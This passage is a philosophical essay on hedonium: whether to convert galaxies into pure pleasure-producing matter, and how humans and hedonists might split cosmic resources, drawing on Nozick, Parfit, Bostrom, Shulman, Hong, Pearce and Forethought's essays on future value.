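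The standard objection is Nozick's utility monster. He thought it plainly unacceptable that we should "all be sacrificed in the monster's maw" to increase total utility. Derek Parfit agreed that it's hard to imagine a life millions of times as good as the best human life, so one might discount our reaction to the monster. But he pointed out that a large enough population of happy beings raises the same problem, and a large population is easy to understand.

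The objection works well against killing people to make hedonium, but it doesn't work against converting an uninhabited galaxy. As far as anyone knows, nearly all galaxies are uninhabited.

Rejecting utilitarianism is not enough to avoid the problem. Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, imagines that the resources for one happy human could support ten digital minds, each with 100 times as much well-being. Replacing one human with ten such minds raises both total and average well-being. Prioritarians, who think benefits matter more when they go to the worse off, also have to count this as an improvement. Suppose a life counts for the square root of its well-being. A human with 100 units then counts for 10, while ten minds with 10,000 units each count for 1,000 in total. If each replacement is an improvement, replacing every human is better than keeping any mixture of humans and digital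 minds.

Moral rules about what we may do to people would forbid this. On many such views, giving away your own resources is admirable but optional, and giving away other people's is wrong. These rules protect existing owners but don't cover galaxies that nobody owns.

### None of it

Someone who thinks bare pleasure is worth almost nothing, or that a stripped-down program would feel nothing, has no reason to make hedonium. Forethought mentions that some environmentalists, and some people who focus on preventing suffering, might want most of the reachable universe left unused as a permanent nature reserve.

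Person-affecting views offer a different reason. The philosopher Jan Narveson summed them up in 1973 by saying that morality is about making people happy, not making happy people. On a strict version, one outcome is better than another only if it is better for somebody. Creating an ecstatic mind isn't better for that mind, because if it were never created, there would be no mind to be worse off. Shulman and Bostrom explain that we would then have no duty to create super-beneficiaries, and would have a duty not to create them if doing so harmed existing people. Nicholas Agar argues that we have reason to oppose creating beings with much stronger claims than ours, since we might end up owing them everything.

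A well-known problem with a strict person-affecting view is that it implies we have no reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. Large policies change who meets whom and therefore who is born, so different people would exist if we limited climate change. The view also gives little protection to future humans who might want the galaxies we had turned into hedonium.

Strict person-affecting views don't quite imply that hedonium is worthless. Imagine a world without hedonium, a second that is the same except that it also contains one blissful mind, and a third in which that mind is 100 times happier. The third world is better than the second because it's better for the mind. If the first and second were equally good, the third would also be better than the first. But these views rule that out, because the third world isn't better for anyone in the first. Hong uses an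 argument like this to show that strict person-affecting views must treat such worlds as incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. This incomparability gives no reason to stop somebody from making hedonium out of an empty asteroid.

Weaker versions are easier to believe. Some give extra weight to people who already exist, which supports reserving resources for them but allows hedonium elsewhere. Others require us to avoid creating miserable beings but not to create happy ones. Some people who hold this second kind of view add that the future as a whole should contain at least as much good as bad, so they might want just enough hedonium to offset the suffering that nobody could prevent.

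### Leaving people a galaxy

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers what we should do if hedonistic utilitarianism is true and we can choose a superintelligent AI's goals. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) describes this as a choice between what is best for humanity and what is best for the universe. Bostrom suggests a compromise in which the AI would turn almost everything it could reach into hedonium but leave a preserve, perhaps the Milky Way, where humans and other animals could flourish for billions of years. He says this would still leave a hundred billion galaxies for pleasure.

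Pearce has proposed something similar, in which hedonium would spread outwards from the region where intelligent beings live, leaving them on an island or an archipelago where they enjoy gradients of bliss. He expects that most people who reject hedonium for themselves wouldn't care if lifeless matter far away, such as a rock on the far side of the Moon, were turned into utilitronium.

In online posts collected in HedWeb's *Less wrong or horribly mistaken?* (2014), Pearce argues that three kinds of utilitarian could accept the plan. Classical utilitarians would get the hedonium they want. Negative utilitarians wouldn't mind it as long as nothing in it suffered, and most preference utilitarians wouldn't care either way. He adds that it is absurd to propose a policy for the galaxy in a blog post.

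He may be too optimistic about the negative utilitarians. They have good reason to worry about filling billions of galaxies with a bare program if nobody can tell from outside whether it is in bliss or agony.

Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies: giving everything to humans, giving everything to super-beneficiaries, and giving 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. Their reasoning also applies to hedonium, though they don't mention it here. A total utilitarian should think the split about 99.99% as good as giving everything to super-beneficiaries. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that, from an ordinary human point of view, the split might be over 90% as good as giving everything to humans, because 0.01% of such vast resources would make people enormously richer than they are now.

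Forethought estimates that our civilisation could affect 20 billion galaxies, so a 0.01% share for humanity would be 2 million galaxies, whereas Bostrom's preserve for humanity is one galaxy.

A simple model shows why a split can please both sides. Suppose the value of the future to a hedonist is proportional to how many of the 20 billion galaxies become hedonium, while its value to the other side levels off as they get more galaxies. With g galaxies, the other side gets g/(g + 0.01) of the maximum possible value, so a hundredth of a galaxy gets them half of it, and each further addition of the same size adds less.

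| Outcome | Value to the hedonist | Value to the other side |
|---|---|---|
| People get everything | 0% | Almost 100% |
| Hedonium gets everything | 100% | 0% |
| A coin toss between those two | 50% on average | 50% on average |
| People get the Milky Way | 99.999999995% | 99% |

Both sides should strongly prefer the last option to fighting for everything with even odds of winning. Someone unsure which side is right might also prefer it, as a hedge against moral error. But if far more is at stake on the hedonist's view, some ways of handling moral uncertainty would still give everything to hedonium, even if hedonism were unlikely to be true. Shulman and Bostrom think it more plausible to set something aside for existing humans.

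How much to set aside depends on how quickly the value people get from extra resources levels off. Suppose each tenfold increase in energy adds the same amount of value, starting from the 2 × 10¹³ watts people use now. The Milky Way's stars give off very roughly 10³⁷ watts, which allows about 24 tenfold increases, and 20 billion such galaxies would allow about 34. The Milky Way alone would therefore give people only 70% of the greatest possible value. With 2 million galaxies they would get 88%, close to Shulman and Bostrom's figure. The hedonist would lose just 0.01%, so on this model Bostrom's preserve looks too small.

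### When both sides want everything

Now suppose neither side's values level off. A hedonist wants as much hedonium as possible, somebody else wants as much wisdom as possible, and each galaxy matters as much as the last. If the hedonist gets 70% of the galaxies, the other gets 30%, and no division raises the total. An even split gives each side 50%, the same as the average result of a coin toss for all of them, so it's better only for people who dislike risk.

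Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the companion essay to *No Easy Eutopia*, discusses a possible compromise in which the two sides fill the universe with something they both value, such as minds that are both blissful and wise. If such a mind produced 90% as much bliss as hedonium and 90% as much wisdom as the other side's ideal mind, each side would get 90% of what it wanted.

Hedonium is a poor candidate for this kind of deal, because it's supposed to be efficient partly because it leaves out everything except pleasure. If adding wisdom cut a mind's pleasure per joule to a thousandth, the hedonist would do far better with pure hedonium in half the galaxies than with a mixture in all of them. As Forethought points out, the best use of resources on each view is likely to be very specific, so a mixture may be bad on both views.

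People with similar views can find it even harder to compromise. Forethought gives the example of two people who both value worship but believe in different gods. No form of worship would satisfy both, though either could easily make a deal with an environmentalist. Two hedonists could have the same problem if they agree that only pleasure matters but disagree about which experiences are best or what sort of matter feels them. If one thinks pleasure requires living tissue and the other thinks computer chips produce it more efficiently, the first will think the second's galaxies contain no pleasure.

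Trade can still help when the two sides want different raw materials. If one wanted only rocky planets and the other only starlight, each could have nearly everything it wanted. Trade can also help if they care about different places or times, or differ in how much risk they will accept. But two sides that both want as much energy as possible for computers have little to trade.

### A welfare-based case for humanity

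Most defences of humanity's share appeal to rights, or to goods besides well-being. Hong wants a defence that even people who care only about well-being could accept. He starts with cases where we seem to care about how groups are doing, such as a choice between protecting the last polar bears and building a mall that would give humans more total benefit. Many people would save the bears. Hong suggests that benefits matter more when they go to a worse-off group, just as prioritarians think they do when they go to a worse-off person.

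To apply this, we add up the well-being within each group, put each total through a function that levels off, and add the results. Suppose the function is a square root and digital minds produce k times as much well-being from the same resources as humans do. If humans get a share x of the resources, the value of the outcome is

**√x + √(k(1 − x))**

This total is greatest when x = 1/(k + 1). If k is 1,000, humans should get about 0.1%. If k is 10,000, they should get 0.01%, which matches Shulman and Bostrom's proposal. With a logarithm in place of the square root, the best split is about half and half whatever k is, because k only adds a constant to the total.

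These shares differ so much that the theory gives little guidance about hedonium. If hedonium is 7 million times as efficient as a brain, humanity gets about 2,900 galaxies under the square root and 10 billion under the logarithm. At 600 trillion times, the highest figure in the earlier estimate, humanity gets about 3 million stars under the square root. It's hard to see how anyone could choose a function without first deciding what share humanity should get.

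The split also depends on what counts as a group. If hedonium that enjoys warmth and hedonium that enjoys music were two groups, humans would get only a third under the logarithm. Hong suggests as a rule of thumb that the features defining a group should help explain large differences in well-being. He allows that groups with similar well-being can also count separately, and says we have to use our judgements about fair distribution to decide which groups matter. That's reasonable, but the theory then relies partly on the intuition it was supposed to support.

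Hong also thinks that adding a new group makes the world neither better nor worse. We would therefore have no reason to create digital super-beneficiaries, but if we did create them, letting them replace humanity would be worse than keeping both. He admits that this principle has an ugly consequence, since it implies that a society that created a new group by oppressing bald people wouldn't have made the world worse. Even so, his theory achieves his aim of explaining, in terms of well-being alone, why humans shouldn't give up everything.

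### Whether a division would last

A division of resources that looks fair in advance might not last. Shulman and Bostrom think it's easier to describe a future in which both humans and digital minds do well than to stop one side from trampling on the other later.

A hedonist with 99.99% of the universe would still want the rest. But if an attack to take it had more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing everything, the expected loss would be larger than the gain. If people had only the Milky Way, a risk of 1 in 20 billion would be enough to deter the hedonist. A smaller preserve is therefore less tempting to attack, though it would also be harder to defend.

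Hedonium itself would be harmless, since a program with no plans can't invade anyone. The danger would come from whoever builds and looks after it. If super-beneficiaries with opinions and ambitions could copy themselves freely and each copy had a vote, they would soon outnumber humans and could vote to take our share of resources. Shulman and Bostrom suggest limits on reproduction or voting like those we would want if humans could make thousands of copies of themselves.

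Shulman and Bostrom also suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to keep the agreement. This looks uncomfortably like breeding loyal servants, and many people would object to genetically engineering children to respect their parents' property. They reply that whoever programs a digital mind has to give it some preferences, so there may be no natural default. They add that such a mind might respect the agreement without inner conflict. Their reply seems stronger for the caretakers of hedonium than for minds meant to lead independent lives, because the caretakers would be built for that job anyway.

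Forethought thinks that superintelligent AI might make unbreakable contracts possible. The expansion of the universe could also help, because it will eventually carry distant galaxies out of one another's reach. Their owners would need to keep the peace only until then. Galaxies close to the Milky Way will stay within reach, so people might want those as well.

### Good futures that miss nearly all the value

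Suppose nobody makes hedonium, and the future goes well by ordinary standards. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people living on Earth or in space. They are free and very happy, war has ended, nature has recovered, and there is hardly any suffering. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask how close this comes to the best future we could achieve.

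Moorhouse and MacAskill measure value using gambles. If a coin toss between the best achievable future and extinction is better than a guarantee of some other future, that other future has less than half the value of the best one. Most people would refuse to give up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for that coin toss. But someone who thinks value grows in proportion to resources should accept the gamble, because even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of the value that all the galaxies could.

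Even a future that uses every galaxy might achieve little of the possible value. If pleasure is all that matters and hedonium is 7 million times as efficient as a brain, a universe full of happy people with ordinary brains would achieve about a seven-millionth of the possible value. But if knowledge and friendship matter a great deal, a universe of what Moorhouse and MacAskill call "happiness machines" could also miss almost all of it. Somebody who doesn't know which theory is right therefore takes a large risk with either choice.

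They also offer a simple model in which several independent things have to go right. Each of five factors gets a random score between 0 and 1, and the value of the future is their product. The average factor scores 0.5, but the average future scores only about 0.03, and a future better than three-quarters of the others scores just 0.034. If the factors were averaged instead of multiplied, a typical future would get half of the maximum.

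The essay's main text doesn't use the word "hedonium", but a footnote citing Shulman's 2012 post does (MacAskill 2025, in *Better Futures*, the collected version of the series). Another note says that the vast majority of possible uses of resources seem to have essentially no value. The essay uses the possibility of hedonium to illustrate a general argument that also applies to people who want something else. It doesn't estimate hedonium's efficiency or defend hedonism.

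The argument also threatens the compromise over the Milky Way, which depends on one side valuing each extra galaxy less. Forethought points out that the universe may already contain vast numbers of other civilisations. If value levels off only across the universe as a whole, humanity's contribution would be such a small share of the total that people with this view would care about the last galaxy nearly as much as the first. To be content with one galaxy, they would have to care specifically about how much difference humanity makes, and Forethought thinks such views have serious problems.

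These problems matter for deciding which theory of value is correct, but perhaps less for making a deal. Many people seem to care much more about having one good galaxy than about having a second, whether or not they could justify this preference.

### What bargaining could recover

*No Easy Eutopia* on its own makes the future look bleak, because the best use of resources is so specific that nobody is likely to find it by accident. *Convergence and Compromise* is more hopeful. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that most people will both come to agree about what is best and be motivated to pursue it, but they think a minority who did could get much of what they wanted through trade.

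Forethought's example is close to Bostrom's compromise. In it, most people in the future have fairly ordinary values and a small group are total utilitarians. The majority could turn the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia and let the utilitarians have the other galaxies, and both would get nearly the best future they could imagine. In return for galaxies the majority would never use, the utilitarians could offer things the majority wanted sooner or closer to home.

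Hedonists wouldn't get all the distant galaxies, because others whose values don't level off would bid for them too. Some people might want to own galaxies as collector's items or fill them with shrines to themselves. Forethought guesses that altruists will be roughly ten times as common among people with such values as in the whole population. If one person in a thousand is an altruist of the right kind, these altruists might make up one in a hundred of these bidders. With equal wealth, they could get about 1% of the galaxies instead of 0.1%.

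Total utilitarians might also become easier to satisfy if they spent resources trying to produce infinite value, a possibility MacAskill notes in *Better Futures*. They would try the most promising methods first, so extra resources would help less and less. A total utilitarian might then settle for fewer galaxies, but would probably not use them to make ordinary hedonium.

Bargaining could fail if a few people held all the power and none of them cared about the right thing. A majority might ban hedonium out of disgust, even in places they would never visit. Threats to make dolorium could destroy more value than trade creates. Bargaining could also happen too late. People might sell their claims to distant galaxies cheaply while they still want ordinary luxuries, but once they are extremely rich, more galaxies may be the only thing they still want.

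MacAskill used to think that the expected value of the future, if we survive, was less than 1% of what it could be. The arguments in *Convergence and Compromise* moved him towards 10%, and after more thought he settled on 5% to 10%. These are personal judgements about a very uncertain subject, but even the higher figure implies an expected loss of nine-tenths of the possible value.

### Whether anyone would build it

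Hedonium won't get any resources unless somebody wants to make it. Pearce thinks the prospect of utilitronium can motivate only "a rare kind of hyper-systematiser", and few people in Inglis's experiment wanted a universe of bare pleasure. Greater wealth might not change this. Billionaires can already buy almost anything they want, yet Forethought estimates that they give away about $50 billion a year, only around 6% of what their wealth could earn.

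Self-interest might produce some hedonium. Forethought mentions that a person might want 2,000 blissful copies of themselves twice as much as 1,000. A very rich person with this preference could fill a galaxy with copies, and might simplify them to fit in more. But most people would probably stop simplifying long before the copies became hedonium, because beyond some point they would no longer recognise the copies as themselves.

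Hedonic Treader doubted that there would be much hedonium because of competition, which could limit how much even enthusiasts make. Suppose two groups start out equal. One reinvests all its income and doubles in size every century, while the other spends a tenth of its income on hedonium and grows by 90% a century. After 100 centuries, the first is about 170 times as large as the second, which controls only 0.6% of their combined resources.

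The second group could avoid this by waiting. It could expand as fast as its rival, claim its half of the territory, and make hedonium only when there was nothing left to claim. So competition could select against making hedonium during the expansion without selecting against people who plan to make it later. Forethought suggests that competition may favour patient altruists, because people who care as much about the distant future as about today will save more. But a patient group could still have the wrong aims, such as building more shrines.

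The hedonists might not need much territory anyway. If hedonium is 7 million times as efficient as a brain, about 2,900 of the 20 billion galaxies would produce as much pleasure as all the others combined, assuming the others were full of minds about as efficient and happy as ours. In that case, competition would have to eliminate hedonium almost completely to stop it from producing most of the pleasure in the universe.

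Waiting is also risky because the group may change its mind. Over 10,000 years of expansion, members who cared a little more about growth and a little less about pleasure would tend to gain influence, and by the end everyone might have forgotten why they wanted the territory.
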